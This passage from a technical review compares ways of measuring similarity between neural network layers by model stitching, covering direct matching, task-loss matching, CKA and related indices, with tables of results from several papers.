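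Balogh and Jelasity ruled out resizing the grids, which blurs activations even when the features match, as the cause. They tested a ResNet with no pooling layers, so that all its grids are the same size. Distant layers still stitched well, and their activations could still be told apart from the network's own. Transformers, whose layers all have the same size, gave the same result. On ImageNet, a transformer showed high similarity between distant layers after only five passes of training.

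With direct matching, by contrast, relative accuracy was low whenever the detector flagged the activations as foreign.

### Is direct matching the better measure?

Balogh and Jelasity recommend direct matching as a compromise between comparing activations and comparing behaviour. In their networks, the most similar layer in a differently initialised copy was the corresponding one this often:

| Method | ResNet-18 | Vision transformer |
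|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Direct matching, scored by reconstruction error | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Task-loss matching | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Procrustes distance | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| PWCCA | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| Random guessing | 12.5% | 8.3% |

For ResNet-18, the advantage over task-loss matching is large. For the transformers, direct matching scored by accuracy is barely better than guessing, and CKA does better than both kinds of stitching. The single-network test, which direct matching passed every time, is weaker evidence than it seems. The identity map matches a layer to itself with a reconstruction error of exactly zero, so that version of direct matching can hardly fail.

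Balogh and Jelasity also ran tests like those Ding and colleagues had designed, on two architectures and three datasets. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well each index agreed with differences in the accuracy of linear probes. Kendall's τ is 1 when two rankings agree completely and about 0 when they are unrelated. The sensitivity test removes directions from a layer, and the specificity test compares layers across differently initialised networks.

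| Index | τ for sensitivity | τ for specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct matching, scored by accuracy | 0.67 to 0.81 | 0.74 to 0.89 |
| Linear CKA | 0.49 to 0.78 | 0.71 to 0.93 |
| PWCCA | 0.62 to 0.84 | 0.30 to 0.76 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.55 to 0.73 | about 0 to 0.93 |

Direct matching is the most consistent of the four measures, but it has some advantage because its score is a classification accuracy, like the probe accuracy used as the standard. The comparison also omits task-loss matching, so it favors direct matching over the similarity indices but does not show which stitching method is better.

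Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025) replied most directly in *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*, where they argued that Balogh and Jelasity's version of direct matching was too weak for a fair comparison. It fitted each map on only 100 images, whereas task-loss matching used the whole training set. If that ResNet-18 kept the standard pooling step near the input, its last two blocks had 2×2 grids, so 100 images gave 400 equations for 513 unknowns per channel. Direct matching also did not update the running averages in the receiver's batch normalisation layers to suit the stitched activations. Fitting on the full training set removed both problems.

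They then tested all the methods on adversarial images, which contain tiny changes chosen to make a network fail. When they trained the stitching layer only on such images, task-loss matching between two ordinary networks made the stitched network somewhat resistant to them but less accurate on normal images. Neither original network had this resistance, so the stitching layer must have created it. Direct matching and their own method, which also matches the receiver's later activations, did not produce this resistance.

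Athanasiadis and colleagues disagree with Balogh and Jelasity on the central point, however. They conclude that the high similarity between distant layers is a real property of the networks, not an artefact of training on the task, because it does not depend on using labels. Their conclusion fits the 2018 results for CNET, but their evidence is not decisive. Their method still rewards a map for reproducing the receiver's late activations, which in a classifier carry mostly information about the class.

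The revised version of the paper, *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, shows that direct matching can also be misleading. Athanasiadis and colleagues trained a sender on CIFAR-10 images with a few added pixels whose colour indicates the class. It learned to rely on these pixels and did little better than chance on ordinary images. When they stitched it into a normal CIFAR-10 network using images with the added pixels, every method, including direct matching, gave high similarity at the deep layers. Smith and colleagues had found the same problem with coloured digits, and replacing the task loss does not solve it.

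For each training image, their remedy generates another that looks different but gives nearly the same activations in the sender, and fits the map to the receiver's response to this new image. If the receiver relies on something that doesn't affect the sender's activations, nearly identical sender activations are now paired with conflicting targets, and no map can fit them all. The similarity of the pixel-reading network then fell quickly to chance level. Csiszárik and colleagues had found that soft and correct labels gave highly correlated results, which may well hold for ordinary pairs of networks. But the remedy works only with direct matching and soft labels, because correct labels contain no information about the receiver.

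The new procedure can also fail. With soft labels, it could not match a large vision transformer well even to itself. Athanasiadis and colleagues do not say which way of fitting the map is best overall, and they acknowledge that there is no independent standard of functional similarity for judging them.

### What task-loss matching can still claim

Task-loss matching can still be defended as useful, even if it doesn't show that two networks are similar. If a stitched network does well on test images, then a linear map exists that makes the sender's features usable by the frozen receiver, however strange the resulting activations are. This result tells us about the two networks as long as an untrained sender does badly at the same cut. Direct matching can fail to find such a map, as it did at the layers of ResNet-20 where it collapsed and task-loss matching succeeded.

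Balogh and Jelasity accept that poor results from task-loss matching can still show a *lack* of functional similarity. The method searches all the permitted maps for the one that does the task best, so if that map fails, a map chosen to imitate activations should not do better. Smith and colleagues object that the training may have missed a good map. Csiszárik and colleagues likewise describe their accuracies as lower bounds. Starting the training from the least-squares map makes a miss less likely but doesn't rule it out.

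The Places network from 2015 is a good example of such evidence. Training with the task loss could have produced strange but useful activations for AlexNet, yet it did not close the gap between the Places and ImageNet senders at C5.
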